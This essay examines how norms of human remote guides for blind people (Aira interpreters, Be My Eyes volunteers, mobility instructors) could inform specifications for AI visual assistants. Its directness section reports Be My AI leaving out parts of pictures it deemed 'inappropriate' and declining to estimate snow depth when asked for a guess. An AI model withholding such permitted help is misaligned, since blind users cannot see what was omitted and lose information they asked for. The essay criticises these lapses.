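# Norms of human remote visual assistance as a source of specifications for AI agents

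## Who guides blind people, and what a specification for an AI agent is

In remote visual assistance, a sighted person on a live call describes what the camera on a blind or low-vision person's phone or glasses shows. The service developed in the 2010s alongside much older forms of help, and since 2023 AI systems have done a growing share of the same work.

The user is the person who receives help, whether from a human or a machine. A guide is any sighted person who assists a user, in person or remotely. A remote guide works through the user's camera and a call. Some remote guides are volunteers, who are unpaid and usually untrained, and others are visual interpreters, whom a company trains and pays. An AI visual assistant is an AI system that answers questions about what a user's camera shows or comments on it.

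Guides and users have worked out norms, or shared standards for how a guide should act. Some are written in company protocols, and others can be seen only in what skilled guides do. Companies that build AI visual assistants must also decide how their systems should act, and these norms are one source they can draw on.

### How blind people travel and find things out

A blind person who travels alone usually combines several sources of information. A long white cane finds kerbs, steps, poles and changes of surface a step or two ahead, but it misses a branch at head height. A guide dog steers around obstacles and stops at kerbs and stairs. The dog does not know the destination, so its handler keeps track of the route and decides when to cross. Hearing works over longer distances, and a trained traveller can tell from the sound of traffic which way a street runs and when the cars alongside begin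 to move. Many blind people also have some sight. A cane, a dog and hearing still miss a lot, such as the number on an airport gate or the date on a carton of milk.

Blind people have long asked other people to guide them. In the sighted guide technique, the standard in-person method, the blind person holds the guide's arm and walks half a step behind. The person feels turns, slopes and steps through the guide's arm before the guide describes them, and stops when the guide stops.

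A remote guide has to do everything with speech. Lee, Reddie and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations for Vision*, interviewed visual interpreters at Aira, a California company that sells remote guidance by video. The interpreters had the user's video feed, GPS position and Google Maps on their screens, but they saw nothing outside the camera's frame. One said of airports that "it's hard to navigate when you're not there". Another complained that some users walked faster than he could describe the pavement. One advantage they had over a helpful stranger on the street was a stored profile of each user, with the user's preferences, frequent destinations and roughly how long the person had been blind.

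| Who or what assists | View of the scene | Touch | Knowledge of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-person guide | Everything around, in all directions | The user holds the guide's arm | A great deal for a relative, nothing for a passer-by |
| Volunteer | Live video and sound | None | Whatever the user mentions on the call |
| Visual interpreter | Live video and sound, GPS position, maps | None | A profile, plus what the user mentions |
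| AI visual assistant | A photo or live video, depending on the product | None | What the user says, plus any saved settings or memory |

Unlike all of these, orientation and mobility instructors teach blind people to travel safely on their own, so a student who does well needs a guide less often. Lessons are typically one to one, on streets the student uses, and cover cane technique, keeping one's bearings and judging traffic by ear. In the United States, two bodies certify instructors. The Academy for Certification of Vision Rehabilitation and Education Professionals requires university study in the field, 350 hours of supervised practice and an examination, with renewal every five years. The National Blindness Professional Certification Board offers a separate certificate, and its candidates learn largely by travelling blindfolded.

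A remote guide has nothing like this training, but often assists a person who has had months of it as a student. Some norms of remote guiding make sense only in light of this. One is Aira's silence rule, under which the interpreter stops talking while the user crosses a street.

### From single photographs to live calls

VizWiz, a research app from 2010, let a blind person take a photo, record a spoken question about it and get an answer from paid workers on the web. Users could not check whether the photo showed what they were asking about, and workers had no way to ask for a better one. Lee and colleagues recount that workers judged many of the questions unanswerable and that users wanted live video and a conversation.

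Be My Eyes is an app that connects a blind or low-vision user live to whichever volunteer picks up. Hans Jørgen Wiberg, a visually impaired Danish craftsman, had the idea after a friend told him about getting help from family over video calls. The app launched in January 2015, and 10,000 volunteers signed up within a day. By early December 2026, Be My Eyes counted 11,514,876 volunteers and 1,133,207 blind and low-vision users, or about ten volunteers for each user. The service is free to users. Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation* summarises an interview in which the chief executive said the service was gaining around 16,000 new users a month.

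With so many volunteers, each gets very little practice. In an earlier interview on Hadley's *Be My Eyes*, a podcast episode from a charity that teaches people with vision loss, the company said it handled over a million calls a year and had 7.4 million volunteers, or roughly one call per volunteer every seven years. At that rate, norms can hardly spread among volunteers through experience. The company also said that well over 90% of calls succeeded and that most failures came from connection trouble. The success rate probably measures completed calls better than correct answers, since a user who hears the wrong date read from a carton has no reason to report a failure.

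Aira instead used few guides and chose them selectively. According to an Aira user guide (2019), fewer than 5% of applicants became interpreters. Recruits took online coursework, practised with blind and low-vision trainers, then did more coursework. They also passed a background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. In June 2024 the company expanded its navigation training, which is now the last step for new staff. Until interpreters pass it, they may describe the user's surroundings but may not give directions or help the user avoid objects. Aira sends calls that involve navigation to certified colleagues.

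Zero Project's *On-demand, remote visual interpreting for the blind and low-vision community* (2024), an entry in a disability initiative's collection of good practice, reports that Aira served between 100,000 and 250,000 people from 2020 to 2024. The company operated in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

Help from trained guides costs money. In Aira's *Consumer Pricing*, a list from 2024, the cheapest plan was $26 a month for 15 minutes, reduced from $65 by a company subsidy, and the largest was $1,160 for 800 minutes. Aira then held prices through 2025, with no plans at that point for an increase in 2026, and raised the allowances by 10%, rounded up to the next five minutes. That makes the cheapest plan 20 minutes, or $1.30 a minute. Extra minutes cost far more, at $100 for 25 in Aira's *Introducing the 2023 Retail Plans*. Many calls are free to the user, though,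 because a business or public body pays. In Hadley's *The Aira App*, an interview from 2025, two Aira staff members named Target stores, many airports, close to a hundred museums and all of Colorado's state facilities as places where calls are free.

An Aira user with twenty minutes a month has a reason to want short answers that a user of a free service does not have, so some of what looks like etiquette on an Aira call may be an effort to save minutes.

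### AI visual assistants in late 2026

The first AI assistants of this kind to reach large numbers of users worked on still photos, as VizWiz had. Be My Eyes added Be My AI in March 2023. With Aira's free Access AI, the user takes or uploads a picture, hears a description and asks follow-up questions. If the user doubts the answer, Aira Verify sends the picture and the description to a visual interpreter, who confirms or corrects it. In the interview with Hadley, Jenine Stanley of Aira urged anyone who had used the AI to read a COVID test to have a human check the result.

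Newer assistants use live video. Google launched Guided Vision on October 1, 2026, as a mode of Gemini Live, the spoken-conversation feature of its Gemini app. *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) lists typical uses: reading tiny labels, identifying the controls on an appliance, finding a dropped earbud, matching clothes and describing an unfamiliar room. When the camera points the wrong way, the assistant tells the user to pan right, tilt down or step back, which a VizWiz worker could not do. The mode runs on phones with Android 9 or later wherever Gemini Live is available.

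Visual interpreters directly helped make Gemini Live's guided vision feature. Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026), citing Google's launch post, reports that Aira spent tens of thousands of hours interpreting data to help train the feature, and that more than 1,000 members of Aira's tester network tried it. The system may therefore already reflect some of the interpreters' habits without anyone having written them down as rules.

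Aira and Google's second joint project is closer still to a human call. Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* includes Visual Interpreter, a research prototype that describes what it sees as the camera moves. Aira offers it to selected testers as Aira AI. The caller can ask for a human interpreter at any time, according to Aira's *Introducing Project Astra*. The Braille Monitor (2025), the magazine of the National Federation of the Blind, reported that an Aira interpreter was also silently present in the trial's early phase. Aira AI was still recruiting testers in mid-2026. Airacast's *June 2026, Innovate with Aira* (2026), an episode of the company's podcast, also introduced the Build program, through which the developers learn from real interpreter calls.

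Several other products do parts of the job. Google's Lookout app reads and describes what is in front of the phone's camera, and in 2024 Google added a mode for finding objects. Microsoft has a comparable app, Seeing AI. Apple's counterpart to Guided Vision is VoiceOver Live Recognition, on the iPhone and the Vision Pro headset (InternetUA, *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру*, 2026).

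Google warns users not to rely on Guided Vision for navigation or obstacle detection, or as a replacement for a cane. This limit is less firm in practice, because a user who asks for a description of an unfamiliar room and hears that the door is ahead on the left will quite likely walk towards it. The Braille Monitor reported that Aira AI's trial excluded outdoor navigation for safety and technical reasons, but that its early uses included finding one's way through airports and hotels. Aira's definitions for its human staff classify finding a restroom in a large, unfamiliar airport as a navigation task, and a new interpreter needs the certificate before taking it on.

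### What a specification is, and why guides' norms are a candidate

A specification sets out how an AI agent should behave, and its developers can train and test the agent against it. AI companies publish such documents for their general-purpose models. OpenAI's Model Spec, public since 2024, ranks instructions by authority. Rules that hold whatever anyone asks come first, then developers' instructions, then users' requests, and finally defaults that a user can switch off. Many of the rules are illustrated with pairs of good and bad replies. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a short list of absolute prohibitions, but otherwise mostly gives reasons and relies on the model's judgement.

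These documents are for every kind of user. Both require honesty and helpfulness, but that is too general to settle whether an assistant should mention the wet-floor sign when the user has asked only where the lift is. A developer needs more specific guidance to decide that.

Aira's policy on navigation is close to a specification. It defines navigation, gives examples of what counts (walking between shops in a mall) and what doesn't (walking from room to room at home), and provides a fallback, which is to transfer the call. But suppose a caller is walking from bedroom to kitchen with an uncertified interpreter on the line, and the dishwasher door is open at shin height. Under the policy, this walk is an ordinary task, and the interpreter may not help the caller avoid objects. A decent guide would presumably say "the dishwasher's open" anyway, and few colleagues would object. The norm that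 guides share is wider than the written rule, and an agent trained only on the written rule would let the caller hit the door.

The main reason to look to guides is that the user often cannot check what the assistant reports. Sighted people catch many of an AI system's mistakes at a glance. A blind user may discover that the assistant misread the date on a milk carton only when they taste the milk, and may discover a misread medicine label too late to avoid harm. Training an assistant on users' ratings, a common way to improve it, also works less well here, because users will often rate a clear, confident but wrong description as highly as a correct one. Guides and users have long worked under this imbalance, in which one person sees and the other acts on what they hear, and their norms are largely ways of coping with it.

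That makes the norms only candidates for a specification. Some may reflect the limits of human guides, who talk slowly and get tired, or a company's fear of being sued, more than what users need. Someone also has to establish what each norm is before anyone can build it into an agent.

### The 2018 interviews at Aira

Much of what researchers know about the norms of visual interpreters comes from the study by Lee and colleagues. They interviewed four interpreters and eight users by phone, for 45 minutes to an hour each, using open-ended questions. Interpreters talked about how they chose what to say and how they dealt with difficulties, and users talked about how the interaction changed from one call to the next. The researchers transcribed the recordings and sorted the answers into themes, with a second researcher coding the interpreters' interviews in parallel. They identified four kinds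 of support: describing scenes, helping with navigation, helping with performances such as a talk with slides, and helping in social situations.

The interpreters had worked in the job for six weeks to a year, and two had no earlier experience with blind people. All eight users were students, which helps explain why lectures, slides and biology diagrams take up so much of the paper. Six had been visually impaired from birth and only one had lost his sight as an adult, whereas in the general population most vision loss comes late in life. The study includes almost no older people who are new to blindness, who have little mobility training and perhaps different wishes about how much a guide should take over.

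Aira also distributed the invitations, so people who had cancelled in annoyance were unlikely to get one. Interpreters spoke to the researchers with their employer's knowledge. Users mentioned very few failures, even when interviewers asked about them. That is some evidence of satisfaction but weaker evidence of accuracy, for the same reason that a blind user's rating is.

Most of the quotations come from the interpreters, so the paper is most informative about what they took their duties to be and how they justified them. It can establish that Aira had a given rule in 2018 and that the staff could give reasons for it. The researchers did not observe any calls, so the paper does not show how often the staff followed the rule, and the views of eight students cannot settle whether the rule was good for users in general. Aira has since hired many more interpreters and rebuilt its navigation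 training, so some of the practices the four interpreters described may have changed.

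## Deference: whose goals and choices the guide follows

Deference means letting the user decide what to do, how to do it and how much risk to accept. Suppose a user wants to reach a hotel's breakfast room by following the lobby wall with a cane, and the guide can see a shorter way straight across the floor. A deferential guide mentions the shorter way, but gives directions along the wall if the user still prefers that route.

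Deference, unlike obedience, requires the guide to make sure that the user knows what they are choosing. *Decisions, Decisions* (Sauerburger, 2002), a conference paper by an American mobility instructor, describes a woman who was thinking of moving into a flat across a busy street from her new job. The street had no traffic light or stop sign for half a mile either way. Her instructor told her that the crossing was unsafe and that a car had once hit a blind colleague there, but she wasn't convinced. He then helped her time it. She needed seven seconds to cross, but she could hear cars from the right only when they were three or four seconds away, and she decided not to cross. Sauerburger thought that another client might reasonably have accepted the risk and that this would have been the client's decision, but called it negligence for an instructor not to make sure the client understood the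 danger.

Deference also differs from neutrality, in which the guide keeps their own opinions out of the call. In AccessWorld's *Aira*, a 2017 review, a blind writer who tried the service around New York asked a visual interpreter whether a green shirt matched khaki trousers. The writer didn't expect an opinion, but the interpreter answered that the shirt was a solid colour and the trousers were neutral, so they should go together. Giving this opinion was deferential because the user had asked for it. A strictly neutral interpreter would have named the two colours without saying whether they matched.

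Deference also doesn't mean leaving people to manage alone. In *The Be Helpful Guide*, from the British sight loss charity RNIB, a man called Dave describes a taxi driver who grabbed his arm as he got out, though he hadn't asked for help, pushed him towards a hospital entrance, let go halfway and disappeared. Dave complained that the driver "never asked what I needed".

### Asking first, and who holds whose arm

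Charities mostly teach the public to get an answer before acting. RNIB suggests saying hello, asking whether the person would like help, and then asking what kind, since someone at a bus stop may only want to know the number of the bus. *Guiding Someone*, from the Canadian charity CNIB, encourages people to offer help freely without assuming that a blind person wants it, and to respect a refusal. Offering help is therefore compatible with deference, as long as the helper waits for a reply before taking hold of the person.

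If the person accepts, the guide touches the back of the person's hand with their own, and the person takes the guide's arm. CNIB's *Step-by-Step* (2022), a manual for guides, forbids guides to take the person's arm or hand, or to push or pull them, because this is rude and works less well.

In the standard grip, the user holds the guide's arm just above the elbow, with the thumb on the outside and their own elbow bent at a right angle. OIB-TAC's *Human Guide* (2023), a lesson for people losing their sight, explains that the upper arm moves with the guide's body, whereas the wrist and elbow can bend, so a user holding the guide's hand might not notice a step down.

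The grip also determines who can end the arrangement. A user who holds the guide can let go at any moment, and according to OIB-TAC the guide will then usually stop and listen. *Sighted/Human Guide* (Chamberlain, 2015) points out that a user held by the guide can't easily get away or use a cane freely. Chamberlain, a mobility instructor, advises a user in this position to remove the guide's hand politely, take the guide's elbow and explain that it is easier to follow this way. OIB-TAC suggests joking that the person whose arm is held is the guide, which in this case "could get dangerous".

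The user and the guide share control while they walk. The user chooses which side of the guide to walk on, and Helen Keller National Center's *Human Guide Techniques* tells the guide to match the user's pace. The guide chooses the path around obstacles and moves the guiding arm behind their back when the pair must walk single file. In Wisconsin DHS's *Sighted Guide Techniques*, either person may start a change of side or direction after telling the other. A guide dog handler may choose to take the guide's arm, have the dog follow the guide, or ask for directions and go without the guide.

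Some of these rules are also meant to prevent injury. When a passer-by opens a car door for the user, the user can't be sure how far open it is or where its sharp top corner is. OIB-TAC therefore has the guide place a hand on the door handle, so the user can follow the guide's arm down to it and open the door. At a table, the guide puts a hand on the back of the chair, and the user finds it the same way. The user then finishes each task by touch, without relying on the guide's description of where things are.

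CNIB tells guides to say that they are leaving and to leave the person by a wall or another fixed point, so that the person isn't stranded in an open space or talking to somebody who has gone.

### The caller leads

A remote guide can't physically steer the user, who can ignore a suggestion or hang up. But the guide chooses which parts of the scene to mention, and the user may know of no others. A guide who thought a user should eat better could leave out the doughnut shop, and the user would never find out. Deference on a call therefore has to cover what the guide chooses to describe as well as what the guide tells the user to do.

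Both large services put the caller in charge of the task. Be My Eyes advises volunteers to start by getting a clear understanding of what the caller needs, and its *What to Expect on Your First Call* adds that they should stick to it. Aira's navigation guidance from spring 2024 asked interpreters and users to work as a team "following the explorer's lead" ("explorer" is Aira's word for a user). The interviewer in Hadley's episode on Aira, who had used the service in airports, said she might want to hear about the food on the way to the gate on one call, and only directions on another when she is late. She said a companion might have wanted to do things differently, but with an interpreter there were "no hurt feelings".

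Elsewhere, users make the same comparison with relatives. Krishna Jariwala told AccessWorld that family members mean well but "get you to do things their way" because it is easier for them, whereas Aira's interpreters "don't tell you how to do things". Jariwala had been a customer before taking a job at Aira, so the praise for the interpreters is somewhat less reliable. The remark about families is easier to believe, since relatives want to save time and worry about the person they are helping.

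Following the caller's lead also means using what the caller knows. A student told Lee and colleagues that the better she knew her campus, the more she could help the next interpreter who guided her there. Corona's *Stop Looking at the Map. Start Looking Through the Camera* describes a call where this went wrong. Corona, a regular Aira user, was walking back to a hotel in Austin with a roommate after midnight. The directions did not match the street, but the interpreter kept going back to the map while the group circled and backtracked for nearly ten minutes. Corona eventually asked the interpreter to stop trying to fix the map and describe what the camera showed. Once they identified a landmark, the interpreter got new directions from a different source, and they reached the hotel in under three minutes.

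Corona concluded that the caller is the "subject matter expert" and the interpreter is the expert in visual interpretation, but added that the caller isn't always right. The caller's reports from the ground are evidence, and when they conflict with the map, the guide should check.

AccessWorld's reviewer had a similar call and didn't complain about it. The reviewer knew of two subway entrances on the near side of Queens Boulevard, an eight-lane road known for pedestrian deaths. The interpreter couldn't see them on camera, and his map showed only one entrance, on the far side, and the reviewer crossed. The interpreter was no doubt calm and helpful, as the review suggests, but a more deferential one would have pointed out the conflict and asked whether the reviewer wanted to search further along the near side first. Users can evidently be satisfied with a call and miss a lapse in deference,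 much as they can miss a wrong description.

### When the profile and the caller disagree

What a user wrote in their Aira profile can conflict with what they want now. One interpreter told Lee and colleagues about a man who had asked in his profile for a lot of description. The interpreter described the street fully as the man walked down it, until he said, "Stop giving me so much detail." They talked it over. The man still wanted some detail, but he had been given so much that he couldn't follow it.

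This case supports the rule that a present request overrides a stored preference. The man wrote his profile for calls in general, without this street or this interpreter in mind, and only he could tell that he was no longer following what the interpreter said. Honouring the request also risks less harm, because the man can ask for more if the interpreter says too little, whereas unwanted talk makes it harder for him to walk safely and even to object.

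The override was narrow. The man still wanted some description, so an interpreter who took "stop" literally would have misunderstood him again, and he may not have changed his mind about other calls. Aira asks interpreters to note in the profile what users tell them works best, but a complaint on one busy street is weak grounds for changing a general preference. A sensible interpreter would give less detail for the rest of that walk and ask at the end whether to change the profile. How much detail a good description needs in the first place is a question of directness.

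Advance instructions carry more weight when the user can't easily speak. Before a talk with slides, one user and her interpreter agreed on the key words she would need, and during the talk the interpreter said them to her through an earpiece. She couldn't easily change the plan in front of an audience. Aira's hand signals still let callers give new instructions without speaking. They include a fist held up to the camera, which means the caller won't be speaking, and a C shape, which means stop describing.

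A guide should give less weight to an inferred preference than to one the user wrote down. AccessWorld's reviewer turned down an interpreter's offer to find a seat in one Starbucks because friends were waiting outside, but asked for a seat in another Starbucks near Times Square. An interpreter who had concluded from the first visit that the reviewer doesn't like help with seating would have been wrong on the second.

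### Three harder cases

Some users want a guide to give them orders. One interpreter told Lee and colleagues that a user might like "being just told do this, this and this", but that this "takes away their independence" and puts them in more danger, especially at a crossing. The danger is a safety question, and Aira has a separate rule for crossings. The independence argument is weaker, because it puts the guide's goal for the user above the user's own. Someone running for a plane may want only to be told left or right. Chamberlain worries a great deal about people becoming dependent on guides, but still lists a rush to the boarding gate among the good reasons to use one, and thinks the best independent travellers generally use one from time to time.

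Not everyone's goal is independence. Sauerburger cites work by LaGrow and Craig in which indigenous New Zealanders valued interdependence more highly and could see independence as a sign of immaturity. That is a sweeping claim about a whole people, but the argument doesn't depend on it, since individuals anywhere may prefer comfort, speed or company. A guide who has known the user for ten minutes can't tell whether the user has a lifelong habit of dependence or is just having a tiring day. The guide should give the orders, and may mention once that a fuller description is available.

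In the second case, a bystander talks to the guide instead of the user. Suppose a shop assistant hears an interpreter's voice coming from a phone and asks the interpreter what size the customer takes. The user should be the one to answer, even though the interpreter may know the size and could save time by giving it. CNIB's manual tells guides to speak directly to the person they are guiding, and although it doesn't cover bystanders, the same reasoning applies. One interpreter told Lee and colleagues that sighted people tend to belittle blind people and treat them like children, and said she used as few words as possible in front of others so that the user would come across as the adult they are. The interpreter in the shop could stay silent, or tell the user that the shop assistant is looking at the phone.

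A bystander's information is still welcome. Corona's roommate tried to describe the surroundings during the Austin call, and the interpreter would have done well to listen. But if the roommate had preferred another route, the choice would have been Corona's.

The third case is whether a guide may ask how much the user can see. Aira asks new users how long they have been blind, and one interpreter used the answer to decide whether to talk about colours or concentrate on shapes. Aira also asks about level of vision in its annual survey, and says the answers help it tailor the service. Users, however, often advise volunteers not to raise the subject, and to describe everything relevant as if the caller saw nothing unless the caller says otherwise. Be My Eyes itself only warns volunteers not to assume that a caller has no sight, and not to be baffled when one knows exactly where an object is.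 According to RNIB, 93% of blind and partially sighted people can see something.

The circumstances explain most of the difference. Aira asks once, before any task, so users don't have to explain themselves to every new interpreter. A volunteer is a stranger on a short call who will probably never speak to the user again, so the user would have to disclose something medical for very little benefit. The volunteer can nearly always ask about the task instead, for example whether knowing the colour of the button would help.

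That may be the better question for interpreters too. Someone blind from birth still has to match clothes and may well want to know that a shirt is green, though Lee and colleagues called colour information "completely arbitrary" for such a person. How long someone has been blind is a poor guide to what they want to know, even if it roughly indicates what they remember seeing.

### The dispute among mobility instructors

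Mobility instructors have argued for decades about how much to leave to the student. The mainstream method grew out of programmes for soldiers blinded in the Second World War. Its critics call it guided learning, because the instructor explains, demonstrates and corrects. The rival method, structured discovery, is associated with the National Federation of the Blind, an American membership organisation of blind people. Instructors who use this method set problems and ask questions, and the student works out the answers with a cane and their hearing.

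*Structured Discovery in Cane Travel* (Maurer, Bell and colleagues, 2007) includes part of a lesson in which a teenage girl stopped and said she thought she was at a corner, but couldn't say why. Her instructor, who was also blind, asked her nineteen questions. She worked out that the ground sloped up and felt rougher under her cane, and that she could hear traffic from the next street, which the buildings had blocked until then. The instructor warned her that a gap such as a car park could produce the same sound. He could have told her all this in a few sentences, but Maurer and colleagues expected her to retain what she had worked out herself and to build on it.

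Nyman (2011), a former head of Nebraska's agency for the blind, argued in *Science and Philosophy* that a blind person who relies on what sighted people report leaves them in control of that knowledge, and that an instructor who keeps supplying it reinforces the habit. Nyman admitted to exaggerating the guided model for effect, and accepted that guided teaching may work better for initial training in specific skills. In *A Q&A about Structured Discovery Cane Travel*, the Professional Development and Research Institute on Blindness says that an instructor who sees a student veer off line while crossing a street steps in only if danger is imminent. Otherwise the student recovers the line and works out what went wrong.

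Such a course spends little time on being guided. In *Structured-Discovery Learning*, the text of a 2002 talk, Ryles (2008) reported that an instructor at Louisiana Tech University spent about fifteen minutes of the whole curriculum on sighted guide technique. OIB-TAC, by contrast, notes that people often learn to walk with a guide before they learn to use a cane. Chamberlain objects that this emphasis teaches students to fear travelling alone.

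*"Traditional" O&M in the Modern Environment* (Sauerburger, 2007) gave the mainstream reply. Structured discovery students wear blindfolds, called sleepshades, in every lesson, even if they have useful sight. Sauerburger had once taught that way and found that clients went back to trusting their eyes when the blindfold came off. Some stepped over the edge of a stair that the cane had just found, because the ground looked flat. Blindfold training usually took at least 100 hours, while people with useful sight often learned to travel safely in 20 to 30. Supporters of sleepshades answer that failing sight distracts and tires students, and that people never learn to trust the cane while they can still look at the kerb.

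Both sides claim to put the blind person in charge, but of different decisions. Structured discovery lets students do their own reasoning on the street but fixes the curriculum. Ryles said that "informed choice does not mean that students can choose not to use sleepshades." Sauerburger would let the client set the curriculum too, and wanted instructors to help clients reach goals "that are theirs, not ours". Ryles's side argues fairly that someone who has never travelled without sight can't yet judge what it would be like, but that justifies a trial of the blindfold better than it justifies the six to nine months of daily blindfolded lessons Ryles described.

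The evidence doesn't settle which method produces better travellers. The Institute, which supports structured discovery, acknowledged that no pure empirical research had validated either one. Chamberlain has since compared people taught by the two methods in *Self-Confidence Levels in Sequential Learning Versus Structured Discovery Cane Travel*, and concluded that starting with guide technique holds back self-confidence. That finding concerns self-confidence, not skill, and Chamberlain is certified in structured discovery and published the study in the Federation's own journal.

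A remote guide doesn't have to take a side, because a call isn't a training session. The Institute discourages guides only during training and accepts that blind people may use them in their private lives. A caller who asks where the corner is should be told, and could reasonably resent being asked nineteen questions instead while paying $1.30 a minute. But a caller practising a new route may ask the guide to confirm only what the caller has already worked out, and deference then requires the guide to withhold the answer until the caller wants it.

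## Directness: what to say, how much and how surely

Directness means giving specific, usable information plainly, including how sure the guide is of it. Suppose a user in a hotel corridor asks where the lift is. "Just over there, by the plant" is true and friendly but useless to someone who can't see the plant. A direct guide says there is a metal door about five metres ahead on the right, which is probably the lift, though the sign is too blurred to read.

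A guide can be direct without being blunt or telling the user everything. If the user asks for the price of the soup and the guide reads out the whole menu, the user has to wait for the one line they needed.

### Describing, instructing, evaluating and reassuring

A guide can describe what is in view ("there's a chair one step in front of you"), instruct the user ("stop"), give their own evaluation ("that chair looks comfortable") or reassure the user ("you're doing fine"). Philosophers of language call these speech acts.

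Everyday phrases can be ambiguous. A guide who says "you're good" to a user halfway down a corridor may mean that nothing is in the way, that the user should keep walking, that the corridor seems safe, or just that there is no need to worry. A blind user can't look up and check, as a sighted person would, so they have to act on one of these meanings and may pick the wrong one.

Guides have practical reasons to distinguish the four. Aira's uncertified interpreters may describe but not direct, so they have to know which they are doing. The interpreter who matched the green shirt with khaki trousers was evaluating.

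Reassurance needs the most care, because it can sound like information when it contains none. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, watched eight blind and low-vision people try an AI system in unfamiliar places. One of them kept asking it questions because she "needed to reassure myself that I was still headed the right way". "The wall's still on your right and the exit sign's straight ahead" would have helped her more than "You're doing fine", because she could have used those details to judge her own progress.

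### The working rules

Directions should be relative to the user's body. *Tips for Inclusive Interactions*, from the American Printing House for the Blind, warns that pointing or saying "over there" doesn't help, and suggests "The door is about ten feet ahead on your left." For items on a table or plate, it recommends clock positions, so a drink at three o'clock is to the person's right.

On a call, the guide sees from the camera's position, which may not match the user's. If the user faces forward but holds the phone out to the left, an object in the middle of the picture is on the user's left. The guide has to correct for this or first ask the user to hold the phone straight ahead. In *Say It My Way*, a study of blind people's use of Be My AI (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), one participant wanted directions such as "to the left of your hand", and another preferred directions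 from an object he could already place, such as his laptop. Directions from the hand work particularly well on video because the guide can see both the hand and the target and doesn't need to know how the user is standing.

Remote guides struggle to judge distances from a live video feed (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2022, *Helping Helpers*), so saying "about three steps" is usually more honest than giving a figure in centimetres.

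When a guide doesn't have time to say everything, safety comes first, then directions, then surroundings. In a hotel lobby, a guide would mention the step down, then the door on the left, and then, if the user is interested, the fountain. Warnings are the most urgent because a late one can lead to a fall. A late direction can lead to a detour, and the description of the fountain can be delayed without harm. The order matters more in speech than in print because a listener can't skip ahead to the important part.

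Putting safety first means warning users about hazards they would otherwise miss, such as a cupboard door open at head height, rather than announcing every object. Chang and colleagues noticed that participants who walked down hallways with a cane seldom asked about obstacles the cane would find, and asked about lifts and signs instead. In rooms, where they often felt their way along walls and tables by hand, they asked what was in the way. APH advises a calm warning, and its example reports construction ahead and then suggests two ways round it, so the user can still choose the route.

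How much to say beyond this is up to the user. OIB-TAC encourages people to tell a guide which verbal cues they prefer and how much they want to hear about the environment. If a user hasn't stated a preference, a reasonable start is a short overview with more detail available, which several of the Be My AI users wanted. One of them wanted the app to continue to the detail without being asked, but another said he couldn't process a lot of information at once.

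Guides should describe neutrally unless the user asks for an opinion, and that includes not leaving things out. A lawyer in the same study started breaking his requests into small questions after the AI omitted parts of a picture that it treated as "inappropriate". He wanted everything in view described "as objectively and neutrally as possible". Withholding an opinion that the user has asked for is also a failure of directness. Another participant told the app that she followed a low-carb diet and asked whether a food was good for her. Just reading out the label would not have answered her question. A good reply would give a verdict and the carbohydrate figure behind it, so that she could disagree.

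A guide who doesn't know should say "I'm not sure" instead of guessing. In person, people can often hear hesitation or feel the guide slow down, but on a call they can't tell from a confident sentence that the guide was squinting at a blurred label. The guide should also ask for anything that would help, such as turning the packet towards the window.

The rule forbids guesses that sound like facts, but it allows estimates. One participant asked Be My AI, "If you were to guess, how deep is the snow?" Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues cite this as an example of the app's persistent reluctance to estimate distances and measurements. Because the man had asked for a guess, he would have known the answer was one. An answer such as "Above your ankles, I think, but it's hard to tell from a photo" would have been more direct than declining and no less honest.

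### Trained and untrained remote guides

These rules are harder to follow than to state when a guide is watching a stranger's shaky video. *Support Strategies for Remote Guides in Assisting People with Visual Impairments* (Kamikubo, Kato and colleagues, 2020) compared trained and untrained sighted guides who directed people with visual impairments indoors over an audio and video link. The University of Tokyo team observed how the guides communicated, then had both the guides and the people they guided assess the guides' performance. Collecting both assessments was sensible because a direction such as "it's just round the corner" may seem clear to a guide who can see the corner but not to the person being guided.

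Kamikubo divides what guides need into verbal description, knowledge of the environment, and awareness that two people are navigating together. The researchers recommended preparing guides for this cooperation, giving them guidelines for verbal description, and finding ways to compensate for their unfamiliarity with the place. Only the guidelines concern wording, and a volunteer who has learned to say "ten feet ahead on your left" still may not know which corridor leads to the lift. If the volunteer gave a wrong direction, good phrasing would make it more convincing.

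Xie and colleagues summarise two studies that found problems with the help Be My Eyes volunteers give, particularly with directions. Avila and colleagues (2016) found that users were unhappy with delays and with the quality of help in finding their way. Kameswaran and colleagues found that volunteers were unreliable and couldn't give precise navigation instructions, which affected users' safety and confidence. These results are unsurprising, since volunteers get so little practice. We can infer little from them about simpler requests. According to Xie and colleagues, many users call Be My Eyes to ask the colour of a dress or to have a line of text read, and use a paid service for tasks like getting through an airport.

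Some of the vagueness comes from missing information. In Xie and colleagues' own experiment, 13 untrained sighted people guided a blindfolded sighted person with a white cane through an indoor space. They sometimes used ordinary video alone and sometimes also had a three-dimensional map, which showed the walker's position as well as room numbers and distance bands that the guides could pass on. With the map, the guides were significantly faster and had a lighter mental workload. The gain might be smaller on a real call, because the researchers had scanned the space in advance and a blindfolded sighted person walks differently from an experienced blind traveller.

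### Be My AI's long answers

Be My AI often gives blind users lengthy answers instead of the specific information they need, according to a University of Maryland study that Mirchandani (2026) reported on in October in *AI can describe a picture*. *Say It My Way*, the university's paper on the app, shows how far the answers fall short. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues had 11 blind people try five tasks in a lab and then use the app in daily life for ten days, in versions 6.0 to 6.3. They collected 418 interactions, 363 of them from the ten-day diaries.

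In the diaries, users contributed a median of 10 words per interaction and the app 160. In the lab, the medians were 20 and 242. At an ordinary speaking speed, 160 words take about a minute to hear, though many blind people set their screen readers much faster.

This was partly due to the app's design, which made users send a photo and listen to a general description before they could ask anything. Six of the 11 users considered this a critical limitation. One woman was looking for her keys in an unfamiliar room and had her question ready before she took the picture, but the app "gave me a bunch of information that I did not want". Another was looking for her TV remote and would have been glad just to hear that it wasn't in the photo, so that she could take the next one. Both women would have been spared the wait if the app had first asked what they wanted to know, as Be My Eyes volunteers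 are supposed to.

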